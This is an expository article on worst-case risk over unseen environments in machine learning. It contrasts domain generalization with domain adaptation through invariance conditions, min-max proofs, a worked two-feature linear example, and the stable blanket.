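# Worst-case risk over unseen environments, and how it differs from adapting to a target domain

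## Environments, risk and what the learner is allowed to see

Supervised machine learning fits a rule, the predictor, to examples that pair an input X with a label Y, and applies it to inputs whose labels are unknown. The textbook theory assumes that the new inputs come from the same probability distribution as the old ones, but often they don't, as when a hospital replaces its scanners or a model trained on photographs from one country is used in another. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and two branches of research deal with it. Domain adaptation prepares a predictor for one new source of data, usually using some data from that source. Domain generalization prepares a predictor for unseen sources, assuming that they share some stable relation with the training sources. The two branches share much of their vocabulary and many of their algorithms, so it is easy to mistake a guarantee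 about one problem for a guarantee about the other.

### Environments and risk

An environment, which many papers call a domain, is a source of data with its own joint distribution of X and Y, written P_e(X, Y) for environment e. A hospital, a year or a single camera can be an environment. The learner (an algorithm and the people who run it) has labelled examples from a finite number of environments, called the training environments. The environment family, written E_all, contains every environment, seen or unseen, in which the predictor has to perform.

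A loss function ℓ compares one prediction with one true label; for numerical labels the usual choice is the squared error. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E_e[ ℓ( f(X), Y ) ]

A predictor therefore has no single risk. It has one for each environment, and the numbers can lie far apart.

The learner cannot observe P_e directly, so it works with a sample. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training examples, pooling them if they come from several environments. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, recalls the classical result that no algorithm asymptotically generalizes better than ERM to new data from the same distribution unless it assumes something about that distribution.

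A distribution shift is any difference between P(X, Y) in training and P(X, Y) at test time. Because P(X, Y) = P(X)·P(Y | X), either factor can change. Under covariate shift, only P(X) changes. For example, a clinic may have younger patients than the training hospital, while patients with the same readings have the same chance of disease in both places. The ideal prediction at each x is then the same everywhere, and a flexible model with enough data around every x will learn it. When P(Y | X) changes as well, the ideal prediction differs between environments, and pooling more data from the training environments does not remove that difference.

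### The cow on the beach

The standard example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), most of the training photographs show cows on green pasture and camels in the desert. The network learns to label green landscapes as cows, and it fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. Grass is a spurious feature, meaning a feature whose relation to the label changes between environments. For example, cows might stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another.

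They posed this as a thought experiment, based on an example in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another by the sea, its most specific label for the animal was "mammal". Some later papers, including *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020), wrongly describe this as a cow-and-camel classifier that Beery's team trained. The measured result in Beery's paper concerns wildlife cameras. A network trained on pictures from ten camera locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine others, although the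 region and the overall mix of species were much the same.

Larger models still have this problem. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Without further training, CLIP got 74.5% right on average but only 51.3% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, which is close to guessing between two classes. The newer SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% and 50.9%. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, gave fifteen large vision-language models multiple-choice questions about images with a misleading cue. On synthetic images with such cues, accuracy was 30 to 50 percentage points lower than on ordinary benchmark questions. Selection explains some of that gap, because the team started from the errors of one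 model, GPT-4o, and kept only cues that lowered accuracy by 30 points for at least one of three models, but it less easily explains why all fifteen models show the gap.

### Where the background sits in the causal story

Why a background misleads depends on how it became associated with the label Y. Ahuja and colleagues separate three cases, using X1 for the animal's shape, X2 for the background, and ε for everything other than shape that affects the label. In all three cases, X1 is a causal feature because it helps determine Y, and only the role of X2 differs.

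The mildest case is a background unrelated to ε. Once the learner knows the shape, the grass gives no further information about Y, so P(Y | X) stays the same however the share of pastures changes, which is called covariate shift.

A confounded background shares a hidden cause with the label; in their equations, X2 = ε + noise. For example, an archive's staff might tend to file doubtful animals under "cow" and also take most of their photographs on farms. The archive then affects both the label and the grass, but neither affects the other.

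The background X2 is anti-causal when the label Y causes it, as in X2 = Y + noise. For example, a farmer puts an animal on grass because it is a cow. As with confounding, the grass then helps predict Y even when the animal's shape is known. ERM will use the grass, but the correlation between grass and Y can vanish or change sign in the next environment.

In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) give an example in which people create the new environment on purpose. An insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A customer who wants a lower premium can change either one, and changing the colour changes the prediction but not the chance of a claim.

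The cow photographs are harder to classify than the usual account suggests. When people label pictures by looking at them, the picture causes the label, and Ahuja and colleagues note that such datasets may contain no anti-causal features. If the shape determines the label with certainty, P(Y | X) never changes and the problem is purely covariate shift. Arjovsky concedes in the thesis that shape correlates perfectly with the label and grass only at about 0.9, so ERM would choose shape if it had unlimited and sufficiently varied data, even from one environment. On this reading, the network fails on the beach because it has finite data and many parameters, whereas with confounded and anti-causal features ERM goes wrong even with infinite data.

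*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, expecting covariate shift only when predicting an effect from its cause. The mechanism that produces the effect should not depend on how common each cause is. The conditional distribution of cause given effect depends on both the mechanism and those frequencies, so there is no similar reason to expect it to stay stable. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) had already linked the direction of causation to covariate shift and to the usefulness of unlabelled data.

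### What data the learner has

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) sorts learning problems by the labelled and unlabelled data the learner can use. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds variants with a single source domain, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the learner has a few target labels.

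| What the learner has | Usual name | Where the predictor must do well |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data from one source, nothing from the target | Single-source domain generalization | Unseen environments |
| Labelled data from several environments, nothing from the target | Domain generalization | Unseen environments |
| Labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs | Unsupervised domain adaptation | That target |
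| Labelled source data and a few labelled target examples | Supervised domain adaptation | That target |

Domain generalization has no target data, so it must assume that some statistical relation holds in both the training and test environments, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out. Methods differ in which relation they assume. Methods that compare environments also need to know which environment each example came from, and datasets often don't record this. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two distributions similar, as ERM requires, but it also removes the evidence about which features change from writer to writer.

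Domain adaptation assumes instead that the learner knows where the predictor will be used and can collect inputs from there beforehand. Those inputs show how P(X) has changed but do not show P(Y | X), so the learner still has to assume something about how source and target labels relate. One popular approach seeks a representation of X that has the same distribution in source and target and predicts the source labels well. Arjovsky describes how this fails when the target merely contains a different proportion of cows, because a representation that detects cows then cannot have the same distribution in both places. In source-free versions, which Li and colleagues catalogue, the learner has unlabelled target data and a model trained on the source, but no longer has the source data.

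Having a few target labels changes how a method is judged. In the setting of Kostin and colleagues, the learner typically has many source examples and few target ones, and its predictor is compared with the best linear predictor for that one target. The method also has to outperform training on the target labels alone. A predictor designed for the worst case over all possible targets may well do worse than one trained only on those labels.

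Target information can also enter less obviously, through model selection. Someone who trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best accuracy in the test environment has used target labels, whatever the method is called. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and do not accept it as valid benchmarking. They regard a domain generalization algorithm as incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

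### A running example

A model with two features, which Arjovsky uses in the thesis, is small enough to solve by hand. Let X1, ε and η be independent standard normal variables, and let

Y = X1 + ε
X2 = a·Y + η

Only the number a differs between environments. X1 plays the part of the animal's shape and X2 that of an anti-causal background, with a as the strength and direction of the link. A linear predictor b1·X1 + b2·X2, or (b1, b2) for short, makes an error that follows from substituting X2 = a·X1 + a·ε + η:

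Y − b1·X1 − b2·X2 = (1 − b1 − a·b2)·X1 + (1 − a·b2)·ε − b2·η

The three variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the cross terms average out and the expected square is the sum of the squared coefficients:

R_a(b1, b2) = (1 − b1 − a·b2)² + (1 − a·b2)² + b2²

The predictor (1, 0) uses only X1. Its risk is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which does not depend on a. More generally, Kühne and colleagues state that if Y is a function of its causes plus independent noise, and no intervention acts on Y itself, the predictor that applies this function has a squared-error risk equal to the noise variance in every environment. If the noise were not additive, the risk could still vary with the distribution of the causes.

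The learner now gets equal amounts of labelled data from a = 1 and a = 2, enough to ignore sampling error. ERM minimises the average of the two risks. For any fixed b2, the best b1 is 1 − 1.5·b2. With that b1, the average risk is 1 − 3·b2 + 3.75·b2², which is smallest at b2 = 0.4. ERM therefore returns (b1, b2) = (0.4, 0.4), with an average training risk of 0.4.

| Environment | Risk of (1, 0) | Risk of ERM's (0.4, 0.4) | Lowest risk attainable there |
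|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (training) | 1 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| a = 2 (training) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| a = −1 (unseen) | 1 | 3.12 | 0.5 |

In both training environments ERM does far better than (1, 0), and the average training loss doesn't reveal any problem with it. ERM also does better in unseen environments with a between roughly 0.46 and 3.54. But at a = −1 the link between X2 and Y is reversed, and ERM's risk is 1² + 1.4² + 0.4² = 3.12, more than three times that of (1, 0), which ignores X2.

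The last column comes from the least-squares weights for a single environment, 1/(1 + a²) on X1 and a/(1 + a²) on X2, which give a risk of 1/(1 + a²). For a = −1 the best predictor is (0.5, −0.5), which uses the background with the sign reversed and has half the risk of (1, 0). A learner that knows the form of the equations could find this predictor from unlabelled data in that environment, because the covariance of X1 and X2 equals a. Unlabelled data alone would not be enough, because they would look the same if X2 were instead a·X1 plus independent noise of variance a² + 1, and X2 would then add nothing to X1 as a predictor of Y.

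Someone who must fix b1 and b2 before knowing a wants a predictor with low risk in every allowed environment, while someone who knows that the data will come from a = −1 only needs low risk in that environment.

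## The min-max objective and the invariance condition

One way to judge a predictor before knowing its test environment is by its worst-case risk, the largest risk it has in any environment of the family. Minimising this number over all predictors gives the min-max objective:

min over f of [ max over e in E_all of R_e(f) ]

This is a game in which the learner moves first. The learner announces f, and an adversary who has seen f picks the environment where f does worst. The lowest worst-case risk that any predictor can reach is the value of the game. (If E_all is infinite there may be no largest risk, and the least upper bound, or supremum, takes its place.)

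Arjovsky adopts this objective with some reservations. An alternative is to average the risks, weighting each environment by its probability, but people seldom know these probabilities, and even if they did, the integrals would often be intractable. Taking the maximum has a drawback too. If one hospital's records are so noisy that every predictor does badly there, that hospital alone determines the worst-case risk, and a predictor that does needlessly badly elsewhere can have the same worst-case risk as one that does well. One remedy is to measure regret instead of risk.

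### Why E_all needs limits

Suppose E_all contains every joint distribution of X and Y, the labels are numerical, and the loss is squared error. Then for any predictor f, there is an environment in which Y always equals f(X) + 100, so the risk there is 10,000. Since any larger number could replace 100, every predictor has infinite worst-case risk, and minimizing that risk gives no basis for choosing between them.

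With two classes the risks can stay finite, but the outcome is no more useful. Suppose f outputs a probability for each label, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. The adversary assigns each input the label that f gave the lower probability. The learner minimises its worst-case loss by outputting 50% for every input, which guarantees a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, but ignores the input. More training data would not help, because labelled examples of cows from ten countries do not rule out an eleventh country where people label cows as camels.

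Arjovsky therefore calls the problem unsolvable without assumptions. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, 2018) believe that any nontrivial result needs an assumption about the test environment itself.

### The invariance condition

Ahuja and colleagues limit E_all as follows. There is a representation Φ*, a function that turns X into Z = Φ*(X), such that for any two environments e and o in E_all and every value z,

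E_e[ Y | Z = z ] = E_o[ Y | Z = z ]
Var_e[ Y | Z = z ] = ξ²

The first line means that the mean of Y given Z = z is the same function m(z) in every environment. The invariant predictor, m∘Φ*, applies m to the representation. In the second line, ξ² measures how much Y still varies once Z is known, and it is the same for all environments and all values of z.

In the running example, Φ* keeps X1 and drops X2. Then m(z) = z, and ξ² = 1, the variance of ε. Keeping both features would violate the invariance condition, because the mean of Y given X1 and X2 is (X1 + a·X2)/(1 + a²), which changes with a. Under covariate shift, Φ* can keep all of X if the noise in Y has constant variance.

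Arjovsky and colleagues describe the first line in terms of the learner, as the condition that the same final function on top of the representation is optimal in every environment. For squared error, this is equivalent to the environments having equal conditional means at every representation value that occurs in all of them.

The condition does not restrict the distribution of Z. Cows can be common in one environment and rare in another, as long as a given shape is labeled "cow" equally often in both.

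The condition also allows more than one representation. In the running example, Y has mean 0 and variance 2 whatever a is, so a representation that discards all of X also satisfies both lines, with ξ² = 2. Its invariant predictor always predicts 0. Showing why X1 is the better choice requires a second assumption, which comes with the proof below.

#### Constant variance

If ξ² is not constant, the invariant predictor's risk can vary between environments. Suppose that Φ* records an animal's shape and whether the photograph is sharp or blurry, and that the variance of Y given Φ*(X) is 1 for sharp photographs and 4 for blurry ones. In an environment with 90% sharp photographs, the invariant predictor has risk 0.9·1 + 0.1·4 = 1.3. With 10% sharp photographs, its risk is 3.7, although the rule linking shape to label is the same. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) uses this effect to argue against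 methods that push a predictor to have equal risk in all training environments, because they penalise the invariant predictor when one environment contains harder examples.

The condition is even stricter for labels coded 0 and 1. If the probability of label 1 given z is p(z), the variance is p(z)·(1 − p(z)), so a constant variance allows p(z) only two values, which add up to 1. The condition holds in a data set where someone has flipped a fixed share of otherwise certain labels. Ahuja and colleagues use such data in their coloured MNIST experiments, where a quarter of the labels are flipped and the variance is 0.1875 everywhere. The condition fails in a medical data set where the label is clear for some patients and close to 50/50 for others. Ahuja and colleagues state that a similar result holds for the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification.

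#### Sharing the whole conditional distribution

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues make what sounds like a stronger assumption, that some subset S* of the features predicts Y with the same conditional distribution in every environment, so the shape of the noise matches as well as its mean. In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) make the same assumption about a general function h(X) in order to cover images, where each feature is a single pixel and no fixed set of pixels always shows the object. *A robust assessment for invariant representations* (2024) assumes only that the conditional mean is the same in every environment, so that its results apply to as many invariant-learning methods as possible.

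The condition of Ahuja and colleagues neither implies nor follows from a shared conditional distribution, although they present it as the weaker requirement because it concerns only means and variances. If the noise in Y is normal with variance 1 in one environment and a coin flip between −1 and +1 in the other, their condition holds but the whole conditional distribution is not shared. In the example of the sharp and blurry photographs, the whole conditional distribution can be the same everywhere, but their condition still fails because the variance depends on z.

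Only part of each of these conditions can be tested with data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues distinguish the claim that the training environments share a conditional distribution from the claim that the test environment shares it too. A statistical test can reject the first claim, but training data cannot be used to check the second.

Arjovsky also proves a bound for the case where the condition holds only approximately. Suppose that at every value of the representation, the conditional distributions of Y in any two environments differ by at most δ in total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event). Suppose also that the loss never exceeds C, and that in some training environment the expected loss is at most r at every value of the representation. Then the risk in every environment of the family is at most r + C·δ. For example, if a classifier errs on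 at most 5% of the training cases at each value and δ = 0.1, it errs on at most 15% of cases in any environment. Low average training error would not be enough, because a new environment may consist mostly of the hard cases. The bound does not show whether another predictor would do better.

### The proof that the invariant predictor is optimal

Ahuja and colleagues' second assumption is that E_all contains at least one environment q in which Y is independent of X once Z is known. The representation Z is then sufficient in q, meaning that the rest of X adds no information about the label. In the running example, q is the environment a = 0, where X2 = η is pure noise. In the cow example, q would be a set of pictures with backgrounds assigned at random.

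Their Proposition 1 states that the invariant predictor solves the min-max problem under both assumptions and squared error. The proof computes this predictor's worst-case risk and shows that no other predictor can achieve lower risk in q.

**Step 1.** In any environment e, the risk of the invariant predictor is

R_e(m∘Φ*) = E_e[ (Y − m(Z))² ] = E_e[ Var_e(Y | Z) ] = ξ²

because m(Z) is the conditional mean of Y and the conditional variance is constant. So its worst-case risk is ξ² as well.

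**Step 2.** Take any predictor f and split its error in q into two parts:

Y − f(X) = ( Y − m(Z) ) + ( m(Z) − f(X) )

Squaring and averaging gives

R_q(f) = ξ² + 2·E_q[ (Y − m(Z))·(m(Z) − f(X)) ] + E_q[ (m(Z) − f(X))² ]

The middle term is zero. To see why, hold X fixed. Then m(Z) − f(X) is a fixed number, and the average of Y − m(Z) is E_q[Y | X] − m(Z). Since Z carries all the information that X has about Y in q, E_q[Y | X] equals m(Z), and the difference vanishes. What remains is

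R_q(f) = ξ² + E_q[ (m(Z) − f(X))² ] ≥ ξ²

**Step 3.** The worst-case risk of f is at least its risk in q, so it is at least ξ². The invariant predictor attains ξ² by step 1, so no predictor has a lower worst-case risk.

The last formula in step 2 implies slightly more than the proposition. A predictor that differs from the invariant predictor m∘Φ* on inputs that occur in q has higher risk under q, so every other solution must agree with m∘Φ* on almost all inputs from q.

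The middle term can be negative outside q, which is how a spurious feature lowers the risk. For ERM's predictor (0.4, 0.4) at a = 1, the three terms are 1, −0.8 and 0.36, which add up to the 0.56 found earlier. At a = 0 they are 1, 0 and 0.52, so using the background only adds to the risk.

The existence of q also determines which representation to choose. In the running example, the representation that discards all of X satisfies the invariance condition, but it is not sufficient in any environment because X1 always helps to predict Y. More generally, Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that if an invariant representation is sufficient in some environment, no invariant representation that keeps more of X can predict Y any better.

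### When one such environment is not enough

Step 3 compares a risk in q with a risk in another environment, and the comparison works because both risks equal ξ². Without constant variance, the proof fails and the conclusion can be false.

In the photograph example, suppose the noise has variance 1 for sharp pictures and 4 for blurry ones, and E_all contains two environments. In q, all pictures are sharp and the background X2 is random. In the other, all pictures are blurry and X2 = Y + η, where η has variance 1. All noise is normal. The distribution of Y given Φ*(X) is the same in both environments, and the representation is sufficient in q. The invariant predictor has risk 1 in q and 4 in the blurry environment. A predictor that uses the background only when the picture is blurry also has risk 1 in q, but its risk in the blurry environment is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Its worst-case risk is therefore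 1, compared with 4 for the invariant predictor.

Koyama and Yamaguchi avoid this problem by requiring E_all to contain more environments. Under their controllability condition, every environment in E_all has a partner in E_all where h(X) has the same distribution but the rest of X gives no additional information about Y. The blurry environment would need a blurry partner with random backgrounds, where no predictor has risk below 4. The argument of step 2 then applies to each pair separately, so the variance no longer has to be constant. The result holds for squared error and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, among other losses.

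Their illustration is a photograph of a dog on grass. The wind and the light affect how the dog looks, but a photographer can reproduce both in a studio, in front of a green screen, so that the dog looks the same and the background is empty. If the family includes every environment in which a clear shot of an animal is possible, it includes the studio.

The example also shows why the size of the family matters. If E_all contains only animals photographed in natural habitats, the background always adds information, so a predictor based on appearance alone is not optimal. If E_all includes photographs taken in complete darkness, appearance no longer predicts the label by the same rule, and the invariance condition fails. The family must be small enough that the shared rule holds in every environment, but large enough to include environments where no other feature improves prediction.

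### How a very large family supplies the environment

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues do not list this as an assumption, because their family is large enough to contain the partners automatically. Let S* be a subset of features given which Y has the same conditional distribution in all training environments, and let f_S*(x) be the mean of Y given those features. Their family contains every distribution of X and Y with this same conditional distribution of Y given the features in S*, subject to a technical condition. In the simplest case, the condition is that all the distributions have densities. They show in Theorem 4 that f_S* then has the lowest worst-case squared error of all continuous predictors.

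The proof builds the partners by hand. Write X_N for the features outside S*. Given any environment Q in the family, with density q, define a new environment P by

p(x, y) = q(x_S*, y) · q(x_N)

In practice, one can construct P by taking a table of data from Q and shuffling the X_N columns among the rows, so that each animal keeps its label but gets the background of another picture. This leaves the relation between X_S* and Y unchanged, which is the only requirement for P to belong to the family. In P, the background is independent of both the animal and the label, so no f has lower risk there than f_S*. And f_S* has the same risk in P as in Q because it does not use X_N. So for every environment Q, there is an environment P in which any other f has at least the risk that f_S* has in Q. The worst-case risk of f therefore cannot be lower than that of f_S*.

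Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that this requirement is strictly stronger than controllability, as the running example illustrates. At a = 2, the feature X2 has variance 9, so shuffling it gives an environment in which X2 is independent noise with the same variance. No value of a produces that environment, because X2 is independent noise only at a = 0, where its variance is 1. If a can be any number, the family therefore satisfies controllability through a = 0 but fails the condition of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues.

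| | Ahuja and colleagues | Rojas-Carulla and colleagues | Koyama and Yamaguchi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all environments | Mean of Y given Φ*(X), and one constant variance | Distribution of Y given the features in S* | Distribution of Y given h(X) |
| Form of the representation | Any function of X | A subset of the features | Any function of X |
| Where the rest of X is useless | At least one environment | A shuffled copy of every environment | A partner for every environment |
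| Loss | Squared error, with a similar result for cross-entropy | Squared error | Squared error, Kullback–Leibler divergence and others |

The family of environments in Theorem 4 is broad. With S* = {X1}, it includes environments in which X2 is a noisy copy of −3·Y, depends on the product of X1 and Y, or relates to them in some other way that nobody would expect. The theorem's guarantee covers all of these environments, so someone who knows that they cannot occur gives up accuracy unnecessarily to guard against them.

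The family also depends on the subset, as Kühne and colleagues point out. In the running example the empty set is invariant too, since Y has the same distribution for every a. Theorem 4 implies that always predicting 0 is optimal for the empty set's family, with worst-case risk 2, and that predicting X1 is optimal for the family of {X1}, with worst-case risk 1. Both results hold because the families differ, and the empty set's family includes environments in which X1 is unrelated to Y. The theorem therefore does not determine which invariant subset to use. Kühne and colleagues fix the family first and ask which subset is best for it, which leads them to the stable blanket.

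Interventions are another source of such environments. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, let the adversary intervene to set every feature to any value, while Y still responds to its causes with additive noise. If f differs from the causal predictor at even one point, the adversary can set the features to that point, and the risk is then the noise variance plus the squared difference. The causal predictor is therefore the unique solution. Meinshausen had stated this for linear predictors, and Bing and colleagues extend it to nonlinear ones. In the running example, an intervention that sets X1 = 10 and X2 = −10 gives the predictor (0.5, 0.5) a risk of 1 + 10² = 101. Few real environments work like that, but the example shows how much power the adversary has in these theorems.

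### Different ranges for a

The same two predictors can change places when only the range of a changes. The risk formula from the running example was

R_a(b1, b2) = (1 − b1 − a·b2)² + (1 − a·b2)² + b2²

| Values of a in E_all | Worst-case risk of (1, 0) | Worst-case risk of (0.5, 0.5) | Lowest possible worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 2, and also 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
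| −1 to 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| All real numbers | 1 | infinite | 1 |

If the family includes a = 0, the risk in that environment is (1 − b1)² + 1 + b2², which is at least 1. Proposition 1 extends this lower bound to nonlinear predictors. The min-max value is 1, and (b1, b2) = (1, 0) attains it.

When a stays between 1 and 2, the invariance condition still holds with the same Φ* and ξ², but no environment makes X1 sufficient. The predictor (0.5, 0.5) has risk 0.5 at both ends of the range and less in between (0.375 at a = 1.5). No predictor can have risk below 0.5 at a = 1, so (0.5, 0.5) solves the min-max problem exactly, and the invariant predictor's worst-case risk is twice as high. Invariance alone therefore does not make a predictor optimal in the worst case.

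Adding the single environment a = 0 to this range reverses the ranking. A learner with unlimited data from environments between 1 and 2 could not tell whether a = 0 belongs to the family, so whether to include it is a judgement about where people will use the predictor.

The change is more gradual than it appears in the table if the family comes close to a = 0 without including it. Any predictor's worst-case risk is at least the lowest attainable risk in each environment, which is 1/(1 + a²). If a ranges from 0.1 to 2, the worst-case risk is at least 1/1.01, or about 0.99, so the invariant predictor is within about 1% of the best possible.

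When a can be any real number, the risk of a linear predictor with b2 ≠ 0 grows without limit, like 2·a²·b2². Only predictors that ignore X2 have finite worst-case risk, as Arjovsky notes, and the best linear one is (1, 0). Like ERM's predictor earlier, a predictor that uses an unstable feature beats the stable one only in an interval around the training value. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives another linear example. The invariant predictor has lower worst-case risk if the family of environments extends far enough outside that interval.

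A wide range of a can favour the invariant predictor on average too. If a varies at random with mean 0 and variance v, the average risk of a linear predictor is

1 + (1 − b1)² + (1 + 2v)·b2²

which is smallest at (1, 0). Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare the invariant predictor with pooled regression in a model of this form and find that the invariant one has the lower expected error on new environments. If the mean of a is not zero, they find the same once the variance of a is large enough.

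### The maximum over the training environments

A learner cannot compute the maximum risk over environments it has not seen. The natural substitute is to minimize the maximum risk over the training environments alone, which Arjovsky discusses as robust optimization. This solves a different problem from the min-max objective, although it resembles a sample version of it.

Suppose the training environments are again a = 1 and a = 2. For any fixed predictor, the risk as a function of a is an upward-opening parabola or flat, so its maximum between 1 and 2 is always reached at one of the two ends. Minimising the larger of the two training risks is therefore the same as minimising the worst risk over the whole range from 1 to 2, and both give the weights (0.5, 0.5). These are also the ordinary least-squares weights for a = 1 alone, so robust optimization gives the same predictor as it would without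 any data from a = 2. At a = −1 the risk of this predictor is 3.5, somewhat worse than the 3.12 of ERM.

Arjovsky proves more generally that, under standard regularity conditions, the predictor that minimises the largest training risk is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. This remains true if one first subtracts a fixed baseline from each risk to stop noisy environments from dominating. ERM uses equal weights, while the weights in robust optimization depend on which environments are hardest. In the example, the robust weights are 1 for a = 1 and 0 for a = 2.

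No weighting of the training environments would have produced (1, 0). At that point, the derivative of the average risk with respect to b2 is −2 times the weighted average of a. The training values of a are 1 and 2, so that average is positive for any weights, and a small positive coefficient on X2 always lowers the average risk. In Arjovsky's terms, such methods interpolate between the training environments, but a problem like this one requires extrapolation.

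The result would be different if the training environments lay on both sides of zero. With a = −1 and a = 1 in equal amounts, the average risk is 1 + (1 − b1)² + 3·b2², and both ERM and robust optimization return (1, 0) when restricted to linear predictors. A nonlinear predictor can still achieve a risk below 1 in both environments. The product X1·X2 tends to be positive when a = 1 and negative when a = −1, so the inputs partly indicate the environment and therefore which sign the coefficient of X2 should have. The predictor would lose this advantage at a = 0, which is not in the training set.

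The data from a = 1 and a = 2 contain evidence against using X2, but minimizing the average or maximum training risk does not use that evidence. Regressing Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, while regressing Y on X2 alone gives 2/3 in the first and 4/9 in the second. Comparing the coefficients across environments shows that the relation between X2 and Y is unstable, even though X2 lowers the risk in both. IRM turns this comparison into a training method.

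## When the invariant predictor is not the best worst-case choice

A problem with many features can have many invariant sets of features. Theorem 4 of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues does not settle which one to use, because it uses a different family of environments for each set. Someone who has already fixed the family needs to compare all predictors, invariant or not, over that one family.

In practice, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues test every subset of the features for invariance and, among those that pass, keep the one that predicts best on held-out training data. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), who wanted to find the causes of Y, keep only the features common to all the subsets that pass. If the training environments happen to be identical, every subset passes, so the first rule keeps every useful feature and the second keeps none. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing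 Variable Selection and Regression*, average the predictions of many subsets, giving large weights to those that are both stable and predictive. They also define the single subset that such a search should ideally find, which they call the stable blanket.

### The stable blanket

The definition uses a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable (a parent) to the variables it directly affects (its children). An extra node E stands for the environment and has arrows to the features whose mechanisms can change, but none to Y.

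The running example becomes a useful illustration with three more features. Let Y be the severity of an infection, and let

Y = X1 + ε
X2 = a·Y + η
X3 = Y + X4 + ν
X5 = X2 + ω

where X1, X4 and the four noise terms are independent standard normal variables. X1 is the patient's exposure to the virus, and X2 is a scanner reading whose calibration a differs between hospitals. X5 is a radiologist's score based on the scan. X3 is the patient's temperature today, and X4 is the patient's usual temperature.

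Kühne and colleagues call a feature a forbidden descendant if it is a child of Y that E also points to, or a descendant of such a child. Here, the forbidden descendants are X2 and X5. The stable blanket consists of the parents of Y, the children of Y that are not forbidden, and the other parents of those children.

| Feature | Place in the graph | Causal parent of Y | In the stable blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
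| X1, exposure | Cause of Y | Yes | Yes |
| X2, scanner reading | Effect of Y that differs between hospitals | No | No |
| X3, temperature today | Effect of Y that works the same way everywhere | No | Yes |
| X4, usual temperature | Other cause of X3 | No | Yes |
| X5, radiologist's score | Effect of X2 | No | No |

In every hospital, predicting from exposure alone gives a risk of 1. Adding today's temperature lowers it to 2/3, and adding the usual temperature as well lowers it to 1/2. The usual temperature is unrelated to the infection, but subtracting it from today's temperature removes a source of noise. The best predictor from the stable blanket is (X1 + X3 − X4)/2, whatever the value of a. Using the scanner reading too would lower the risk to 1/3 at a = 1, but the best weights would then depend on a.

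In every environment, predicting Y from the stable blanket gives risk no higher than predicting it from the causal parents. Kühne and colleagues prove this using the mean of Y given all allowed features, meaning those that are not forbidden. This mean is the same function in every environment, and it depends only on the features in the stable blanket. The stable-blanket predictor therefore equals this mean, so no other predictor that uses only allowed features has lower risk. Pfister and colleagues had proved that the stable blanket has the lowest average risk among invariant sets, whereas this result holds in each environment separately.

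The comparison can change if people choose the environment after seeing the predictor. Kühne and colleagues give an example with two environments, in which Y is 0 or 1 and the loss is the squared error of a predicted probability (the Brier score). The parent-based predictor has risks 1/4 and 2/9 in the two environments, and the stable-blanket predictor has risks 1/4 and 0. The person choosing the environment wants the average squared prediction to be small. This person picks the second environment under the parent-based predictor, which then has risk 2/9, and the first under the stable-blanket predictor, which then has risk 1/4. The stable-blanket predictor ends up with the higher risk, even though its risk is no higher in either environment, because it leads the person to choose the harder one.

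This reversal cannot happen when an adversary simply maximises the learner's risk. It also cannot happen when someone chooses the environment to raise or lower the average prediction, at a cost that does not depend on the predictor. In any environment, the average prediction of both predictors equals the mean of Y, so that person would choose the same environment under either.

### Two sufficient conditions for worst-case optimality

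The stable blanket leaves out the forbidden descendants, and a predictor that uses them might have lower worst-case risk. Theorem 5 of Kühne and colleagues rules this out under either of two conditions.

**Condition A1.** For every environment e in the family, the family also contains a partner e′ where the stable-blanket features have the same distribution as in e and the forbidden descendants give no information about Y beyond what the allowed features give.

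Condition A2 requires that any child of Y downstream of an intervened child is also an intervened child. It also requires that every environment has a counterpart in which independent noise replaces all the intervened children and every other mechanism is unchanged.

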